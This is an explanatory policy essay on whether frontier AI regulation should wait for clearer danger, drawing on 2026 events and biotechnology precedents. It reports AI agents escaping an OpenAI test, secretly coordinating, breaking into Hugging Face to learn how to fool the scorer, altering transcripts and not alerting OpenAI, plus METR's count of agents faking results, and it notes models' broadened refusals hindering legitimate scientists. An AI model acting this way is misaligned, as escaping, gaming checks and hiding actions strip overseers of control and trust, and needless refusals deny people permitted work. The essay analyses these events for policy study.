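In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that turned out to be extremely good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major web browser and one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and gave access to several dozen organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair the flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

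This demonstrated an ability, as the synthesis of poliovirus did in 2002, and it did no known harm. Anthropic could restrict access to its model, but the makers of the poliovirus could only warn people about a method that others could already copy.

The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that organisations were racing to patch flaws that AI had found, and that hurried patches can break things. The US director of national intelligence blamed such patching for an outage at the National Security Agency that month.

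### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke out of an OpenAI test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the dates.

| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | The main attack begins |
| 11–13 | The attack is at its height |
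| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether the breach affected its data |
| 19 | One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raises an alert |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 | OpenAI takes responsibility in public |

OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on problems from a cybersecurity test. The problems were so hard that some may have had no solution. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and files, sent more than 70,000 of them, and divided up the work. Around 700 took part in the attack.

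The models attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They were not looking for the answers, because they already had a way to produce answers without solving the problems properly. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, and most of those continued. *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Basu, 2026) reports that only a handful considered alerting OpenAI and none did.

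OpenAI published its own findings on 26 August, the same day as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent six days at OpenAI. They focused on 7 to 13 July, so the public depends mostly on OpenAI for what happened in the weeks before, when the agents were already communicating. The investigators also had far more text than they could read, so they used AI to search it, which sometimes missed evidence or confidently gave wrong answers. The agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined.

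The economic damage was small, but OpenAI admitted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a September New York Times report which revealed that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier. This was not the only such case. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

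Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get".

### Attempts at biological misuse

On 10 September Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five involved work that could have supported biological weapons, and two of them concerned gain-of-function research on dangerous viruses. In one case, Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made a mosquito-borne virus more harmful.

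No known harm followed, and it is hard to say how much Anthropic prevented, because the same research might lead to better vaccines and the company could not be sure what the people behind the requests intended. Anthropic saw the cases as evidence that research groups linked to hostile states routinely get around its access controls. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, quote its conclusion that the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat.

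The misuse involved older or weaker versions of Claude, apart from one case of someone trying to copy a model's abilities. The disclosure about newer models was more worrying. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, reports that Anthropic considered its 2025 models well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer give that assurance about its newer ones. The newer models therefore refuse a much wider range of biological questions. If the danger is smaller than Anthropic fears, these refusals needlessly hinder scientists with legitimate questions.

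### The rules that already had legal force

Some binding rules were in place before most of these events. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, 12 days after OpenAI's admission. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale in Europe, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

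Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Anthropic had also disclosed that its agents got out of test environments and into other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission can regulate the models companies sell but not the tests in which the agents escaped.

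In the United States, the states have acted first. California's governor signed a transparency law for frontier AI in September 2025, New York's governor signed one that December, and Illinois has adopted one too. California's law took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state. New York's is due to take effect in January 2027. These laws mainly require disclosure, and a company does not need a state's approval to train or release a model.

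### A statement, an accord and a blocked bill

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

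The 2026 statement calls for the ability to slow down, and its signatories kept working. Berg and his colleagues asked for more in 1974, and stopped their own experiments at the same time. But the signatories had a harder problem than the biologists, because a company that stops alone may fall behind.

By September, Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But on 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to legislate before the November elections was essentially gone. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that wider talks between the parties had stalled by the end of the month.

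On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with President Trump at the White House. Trump called it "morally binding". It provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried to pass a bill to create an AI Safety Board that could set enforceable standards. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would require developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Developers would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

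Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can stop, and the Republican Ted Cruz objected. Cruz thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power. He wanted a role for independent judges and a federal standard to address the patchwork of state laws, and said he was working on his own bill about catastrophic risks. His objection is therefore weak evidence of how a full vote would have gone.

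The bill would have been an imperfect answer to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told the public within a day of finding the evidence, so a 72-hour deadline would have changed nothing. The model that led the attack was a research prototype used only inside the company, so a review before release would not have covered it. The bill's security standards might have helped if they had required OpenAI to isolate its tests properly.

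The accord also had a predecessor in the voluntary commitments that seven companies made in July 2023 and eight more made that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Three years later, the White House was still relying on voluntary commitments, as the American government did for 14 years with DNA synthesis.

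### What the companies did

OpenAI slowed its frontier development after the attack and tightened its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. Anthropic went further in one respect by committing in September to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices from inside (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

Anthropic announced in October that six METR employees had this access. It cannot veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR, to place assessors inside the company. These evaluators can report a problem but cannot order anyone to fix it.

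On 30 November Amodei announced three more measures. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). The company has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable.

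Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also outlines a federal law that would require outside testing and let the government block both releases and internal training. Pausing releases reduces the risk of public misuse, but it does not address the danger seen at Hugging Face, where no customer was involved.

| Date | Measure | Force |
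|---|---|---|
| July and September 2023 | Company commitments to the White House | Voluntary |
| August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models | Binding, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| From September 2025 | Transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois | Binding |
| September 2026 | White House accord | Voluntary |
| September 2026 | Warner's bill | Would be binding, but Cruz objected |
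| October and November 2026 | Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's training delay and release pause | Voluntary |

### More AI as the remedy

Some responses to these events increased the use of AI. Anthropic responded to the danger of Mythos Preview by using it for cyberdefense. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an open letter warning of a "limited window" to prepare for widespread AI-powered cyberattacks. Companies are now using AI to find and fix security gaps. METR and Redwood needed AI to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

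This is probably right for cyber defence. Software has too many flaws for people to find by hand, and a defender who repairs one closes it to every attacker. But relying on AI for defence also makes AI harder to give up, just as doctors became more dependent on antibiotics when they turned to newer ones after penicillin failed. An organisation that can protect itself only with the latest models has a reason to oppose any rule that would delay the next one.

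The White House did not treat safety as a reason to use less AI. On the day of the accord, it also launched an AI-powered website for federal services.

### Who regards the danger as salient?

By the test used for the biotechnology cases, the danger from frontier AI has been salient since 2023.

| Date | Year | Event |
|---|---|---|
| First expert warning | 1960 | The mathematician Norbert Wiener warns of machines that pursue the wrong purpose |
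| Salience | 2023 | President Biden's executive order on AI |
| First serious harm | Disputed | The known intrusions did limited damage |
| First binding rule | 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models |

The 63 years from warning to salience are misleading, because Wiener was writing about machines that nobody could yet build. The gap is seven years, the same as the median for biotechnology, if we count from 2016, when Amodei and other researchers published a list of practical safety problems. The two years from salience to a binding rule also match the biotechnology median. One could instead date the first rule to 2023, when Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but Trump revoked the order within 15 months.

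The response lag has passed three years and is still growing. That would be short for DNA synthesis, but it is long for AI because, at METR's recent doubling time of 129 days, the length of tasks that models can complete would have grown several hundredfold since Biden's order.

The specific danger that agents might act against their developers' wishes became salient later. If we date that from OpenAI's admission on 21 July 2026, the White House accord took 70 days and Anthropic announced its training delay after 132. On 5 December, after 137 days, the United States had no new federal law.

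People inside the industry are the most alarmed. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Prominent figures in the field were also asking for stronger government oversight, according to PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026). The president and the Speaker of the House, who could do the most to pass a law, preferred self-regulation. When reporters asked Trump why he trusted technology leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." There is also little agreement about what a law should do (Gonzalez, *AI fears hasten calls for regulation*, 2026).

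Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Any such bill would still need Trump's signature.

### Is the system working?

A defender of waiting can point out that people paid attention before mass harm occurred. The companies also concealed much less than the Soviet government did after Sverdlovsk. Hugging Face disclosed the breach within three days of the attack's peak, OpenAI took responsibility five days later, and outside investigators published their findings about five weeks after that. The incident did what a warning event is supposed to do, because researchers learned things from it that tests had not shown, with very little harm.

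The closest biotechnology precedent is encouraging too. The harmless laboratory accidents of 2014 led to a funding pause within four months, and Anthropic announced its delay a little over four months after OpenAI's admission. But Anthropic's delay applies only to Anthropic, while the 2014 pause applied to everyone who wanted federal money for gain-of-function work.

Anthropic's six-week delay may also achieve little. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is small because Anthropic has held up one training run while its other research continues.

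The group expects the waiting period to have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait for every new model while AI was rapidly improving itself, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants a law to require would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

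These forecasts are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay. He also wants AI research paused as soon as possible, so he was unlikely to be satisfied with six weeks. The delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same date, provided Anthropic uses the time to make its weights much harder to steal. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both men could be right, since a delay can erase much of one company's lead while barely slowing the field.

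The timing was also lucky. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until a week after the attack peaked, when Hugging Face had already announced the breach. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027, a similar group of agents that was more capable but no worse behaved could take over much of the internet. If such agents attacked, a week's delay in noticing might be too long.

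Frontier AI shares some of the features that accompanied timely restraint in biotechnology. It has few leading companies, and many of the people who run them now ask for rules, though they have a great deal of money at stake. But no American body can refuse these companies permission to train or release a model. The European Commission comes closest, since it can keep a model off the EU market, but it has not yet used that power against a frontier developer.

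## Should frontier AI policy wait for clearer danger?

People disagree about how much evidence governments should have before adopting each kind of rule for frontier AI, and whether that evidence will arrive early enough to use. Hardly anyone wants governments to wait until frontier AI has caused a catastrophe.

### Rules that tighten as the evidence grows

Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, gives the fullest defence of a staged approach. He cites Collingridge's dilemma and the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information they need. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, people could see that AI might one day help someone make biological weapons or might act against its developers' wishes, but not what form these dangers would take or how to test for them. A law written then might well have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the worst risks.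 Anthropic therefore supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents, so that legislators could later write better-targeted rules.

By June 2026 he thought that stage was over, mainly because of what Mythos Preview could do to software. He now compares the best models to aircraft. He wants outside testers to check each one for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three), and he wants the government to be able to block a model that fails. He would accept stricter measures if models later came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but he doesn't think "we should get ahead of ourselves" by applying them now.

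The record of biotechnology gives this approach some support. A badly drafted disclosure rule does less damage than a badly drafted ban such as the 2004 smallpox law.

But each stage works only if the law for it is in place before the next stage begins. In June, Amodei admitted that governments were at least a year behind. Three months later, the evidence had advanced a whole stage, and he wrote that developers had to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. Congress still hasn't passed his June proposals.

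Amodei also argues in the September essay that the pause some people wanted in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so using them to study how advanced AI might go wrong would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are worth studying, and he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

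This is the economists' point that delay has value only if people learn something from it. The argument is good for alignment research but weaker for everything else. Even without a more capable model to study, governments could have spent 2023 hiring inspectors and passing laws, and companies could have made their models harder to steal. Amodei is also not a neutral judge, because a pause would have held back Anthropic.

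### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, reject most restrictions on developing AI. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They would rather make society resilient, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong. For example, they argue that a model often can't distinguish a phishing email from an ordinary one when asked to write it, so filters in email programs and browsers protect people better than limits on the model. They also fear that restrictions would leave AI in the hands of a few companies.

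Resilience is useful even if AI proves fairly harmless. Repaired software also keeps out human hackers, and a well-prepared hospital copes better with a natural epidemic. Much of the response to Mythos Preview consisted of repairing software.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face makes the reliance on slow adoption harder to defend, because no customer had adopted the model that led the attack. Resilience measures can also take a long time to put in place. Screening DNA orders protects people whether or not a would-be attacker has used AI, but the American government took about two decades to make it a firm condition of funding.

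Narayanan and Kapoor have also written that it is "not meaningful" to estimate the probability of danger from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks), because there are no past data. They are right that such estimates are weak. But a government that declines to make one still has to decide whether to let development continue. If it lets development continue, it is acting as though the probability were low.

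### When waiting for evidence keeps people from finding it

The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* described an "evidence dilemma" and warned that waiting for more evidence could make it impossible to reduce a risk if AI suddenly became much more capable. The 2026 edition also describes the dilemma but makes no specific policy recommendations. Companies have still had to decide whether to wait. Google DeepMind added protections without proof of danger in 2025, as did Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

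*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments partly create the dilemma themselves, because their rules affect how much evidence exists. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published an explanation of the cause, and no law required one. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and a system can work well until it fails. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

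Casper and his co-authors respond by separating two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, like a ban on a food ingredient, while process rules govern how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. A shortage of evidence may be a reason to delay substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because they produce the missing evidence. They add that tobacco and oil companies spent years calling for more research before anyone acted.

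One article that Casper and his co-authors criticize, by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others (2024), argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before making any far-reaching commitment. The two sides are closer than this disagreement suggests. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harm, much of which Casper and his co-authors would call process regulation.

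The California Report on Frontier AI Policy also rejects the idea that only harm already observed counts as evidence. It argues that people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode. That is true, but physicists have a theory that tells them how large the explosion will be, and nobody has such a theory for AI. Mirror life is a closer comparison, since biologists have good reasons to fear it and no reliable way to calculate the risk.

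The researchers who proposed the eight criteria for a warning event think it quite plausible that no adequate warning will come. They considered a pandemic that AI helped cause, several military uses, and a cyberattack on power or water supplies. Investigators might never connect the pandemic with AI. The victims of a cyberattack would probably buy more AI to defend themselves, and generals who saw what AI could do in a war would want more of it.

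These predictions are plausible, but the researchers set a high bar by requiring an event that leads people to halt the most advanced AI. Smaller events can prompt smaller steps, as the Hugging Face attack did. That attack is also of a type the researchers left for later work, in which AI systems act on their own.

### The case for pausing now

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. They think it will take many years of slower progress before anyone knows with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) safe. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States can't get the time it needs by slowing down on its own. It needs an international agreement, and they believe pausing first would show China that the United States was serious. If negotiations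 failed, they would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks authoritarian states must not build such systems first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build AI safely. The two men differ mostly about how long the safety work will take. If it needs only one or two extra years, American companies might gain much of that time by agreeing among themselves, but ten years would require a treaty. There is little evidence about how long it will take, because nobody has yet made a superintelligent system safe.

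Pauses in biotechnology have a mixed record. Biologists obeyed the short pause of 1974, but He Jiankui broke an open-ended norm. A pause on AI that lasts until people know how to build it safely would also be open-ended, and companies would have far more money at stake than the biologists did.

### How far the biotechnology analogy holds

AI is moving much faster than most of biotechnology did. The price of synthetic DNA halved every three to four years, while the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles about every four months. Among the earlier cases, only penicillin resistance in Mary Barber's hospital grew at a comparable pace, doubling about every seven months in the late 1940s. Restraint did not catch up with the resistance, and new antibiotics helped doctors instead.

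The number of actors looks more promising, because only a handful of companies train the leading models, much as only a handful of laboratories could join genes in 1974. But anyone can download somewhat weaker models and use them without supervision. Limits on training would therefore cover few actors, as the successful recombinant DNA rules did, while limits on use would have to cover many, like the mostly unsuccessful attempts to control antibiotics.

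The best reason to doubt that AI should follow the cautious cases is that delay could mean losing benefits. The 1974 pause postponed some experiments for seven months. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. But people could still use current models if the next one were delayed. Faster drug approval could also make up for some of the lost time, since drugs typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, by Amodei's figures.

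Secrecy is a problem in both fields. AI developers are far more open than the Soviet government was about Sverdlovsk. When Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's assessment, METR was still able to publish a table of what it could and could not discuss. But new abilities now appear first in models that only a company's own staff can use, so governments depend on the company to disclose them.

Whether people can undo a mistake depends on where the model is. A developer can switch off a model on its own computers within hours, far faster than a country can remove a drug from its farms. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded or stolen its weights. In that respect it is like an organism released into the wild, though it still needs someone's computers to run on.

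The difficulty of attribution varies just as much. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' role four days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. A pandemic would be far harder to trace, because investigators would have to discover where the pathogen came from and then whether AI had helped make it. An AI company's records might show whether AI had helped, but only if the culprit had used its model and the company had kept the conversations.

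The last difference has no real parallel in biotechnology. Cheaper DNA helped biologists, but it did not double the speed at which DNA became cheaper. AI may already be speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a similar amount. Mowshowitz takes METR's assessment to mean that no bottleneck is in sight, but EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) points out that METR had no decisive evidence that AI caused the gain.

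### How long a response can take

The timing condition can be applied to AI using METR's doubling time of 129 days for task length (range 104 to 158, according to Metavert). If danger grows in step with task length, the trend continues, and the unacceptable level is 16 times the alarm level, people have four doublings, or about 17 months, to respond.

| Precedent | Time taken | Growth in task length over that time | Fastest doubling that a 16-fold margin allows |
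|---|---|---|---|
| American funding pause after the 2014 accidents | 4 months | About 2-fold | 1 month |
| NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA | 2 years | About 50-fold | 6 months |
| Swedish ban on growth promoters | 18 years | 51 doublings | 4.5 years |
| American screening of synthetic DNA | About 21 years | 59 doublings | About 5 years |

No trend in AI is likely to last 18 years, so the figure of 51 doublings is not a literal forecast. It shows only that a response as slow as Sweden's, the quickest of any country on growth promoters, would be useless against a danger growing this fast. Even the NIH guidelines, one of the fastest successes on record, would have come about seven months too late. The 2014 pause would have been in time, but that comparison makes the government look more effective than it was, because officials had been arguing about such research since 2011 and the pause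 did not settle the matter.

The answer depends heavily on some of the assumptions and very little on others.

| Change to the assumptions | Time available |
|---|---|
| None | 17 months |
| Task length doubles every 104 days | 14 months |
| Task length doubles every 158 days | 21 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | 15 months |
| Danger grows as the square of task length | 8 months |
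| Danger grows as the square root of task length | 34 months |
| The unacceptable level is 4 times the alarm level | 8 months |
| The unacceptable level is 256 times the alarm level | 34 months |

A two-year response comes in time in only two of these rows. This holds across the range around METR's figure, and the figure itself seems solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although the task lengths for individual models were much less certain.

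The more important question is whether task length is a good guide to danger. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with clear criteria for success, and that real work is messier. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) finds that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty. Tasks that take a person two minutes and tasks that take 30 are almost equally difficult for AI, so models could pass through that range without improving much. Leading models passed through it in about 2023 and 2024, which means a trend fitted from 2023 may overstate how fast they have improved.

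Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a broader objection. He calculates that the benchmark trend implies the best models in September could complete tasks of almost 27 hours with 80% reliability, while data on how OpenAI's own staff use AI imply about 12 minutes, 133 times less. The lower figure would be reassuring about the present, but a gap of 133 times is only about seven doublings, so at the same rate of growth every date would move back by roughly two and a half years. The time between the alarm and the disaster would stay the same. Naam also finds that the real-work figure grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October. That would lengthen the time available, but four months is a short record, and he had little or no comparable data from Anthropic.

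The type of danger also matters. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November update, models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff judged none useful. Epoch AI found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Hackers can also see at once whether a break-in has worked, so the fast trend is probably a fair guide to cyberattacks, but it is a poorer guide to biological weapons, which take slow laboratory work.

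Amodei's September forecast allows a rough check that does not use task length. He feared a takeover of much of the internet between March and September 2027, 8 to 14 months after the attack on Hugging Face. A response that took two years from the attack would arrive in July 2028, after that period. If the danger takes three times as long to arrive as he feared, counting from his forecast, it would come between March 2028 and September 2029, and the same response might be in time.

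### What the middle courses would cost

Governments have options between waiting and pausing. The published estimates mostly concern how much delay these options would cause, so the drawbacks below are matters of judgement.

| Measure | What it adds | Cost if the danger proves small |
|---|---|---|
| Early reporting duties | Evidence | Staff time and some loss of trade secrets |
| Means to slow down, built in advance | A faster response | Idle inspectors and tools, and a power that officials could abuse |
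| Agreed triggers | Less argument once signs appear | Little, unless a trigger goes off by mistake |
| Safety margins below the feared level | Time | Delay to every model near the limit |

A duty to report would be the least burdensome measure, since the largest developers already write safety reports. It would mainly make those reports complete and comparable. Anthropic worries that details could help its rivals, which is a reason to send some of them to officials in confidence. However, a duty to report would not restrain developers, and officials may ignore what they read. The FDA delayed action on animal feed for a long time even though it knew the danger well.

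Agreed triggers impose little burden until they go off. If one harmless model in five set off a trigger, and each false alarm delayed a release by 60 days, the average delay would be 12 days per harmless model. The harder problem is choosing a measure that stays meaningful. Bommasani and his colleagues call thresholds imperfect but necessary, and want officials to be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its level. Lifland doubts that anyone can yet judge reliably whether a company's safeguards match its models' abilities. He sees more promise in capping the computing power companies use for AI research, which would avoid some of those judgements but also restrict harmless research.

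If the danger is small, a safety margin is the most wasteful of the four, because it holds back models that would have done no harm. At 129 days per doubling, stopping at a quarter of the feared level means stopping more than eight months early, and the delay lasts until someone shows that going further is safe. Amodei's proposed waiting period is milder, since on Lifland's estimates it would delay the automation of white-collar work by about four months.

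In a hypothetical case where advanced AI would save a million lives a year, a four-month delay would result in about 330,000 deaths. To be justified, the delay would have to lower the probability of a disaster that kills all eight billion people alive by more than one in 24,000. If the disaster would kill ten million, the delay would have to lower its probability by more than three percentage points, which is a lot to expect from four months. Much of the disagreement about margins is therefore about how bad the worst outcome could be.

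Governments would need less of a safety margin if they built the means to slow AI development in advance. A government that needs two years to respond has to start when the danger is at one-fiftieth of the unacceptable level. If it can respond in four months, it can wait until the danger is at about half that level, and the public keeps most of the benefits in the meantime. The FDA already had such means when it closed James Wilson's gene therapy trials.

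For AI, the equivalent would be a law that lets an agency halt a training run, inspectors who know how to check that it has stopped, and permission for companies to agree on limits, since Amodei says some of that coordination is now legally difficult. If the danger proved small, governments would have paid inspectors who had little to do. The larger risk is that officials would use the power to favour one company over another or to respond to a false alarm. Amodei would confine the power to his four dangers and add protections against political favouritism. A right of appeal and an expiry date for each order would also make mistakes easier to correct, as they were under the NIH rules on recombinant DNA.
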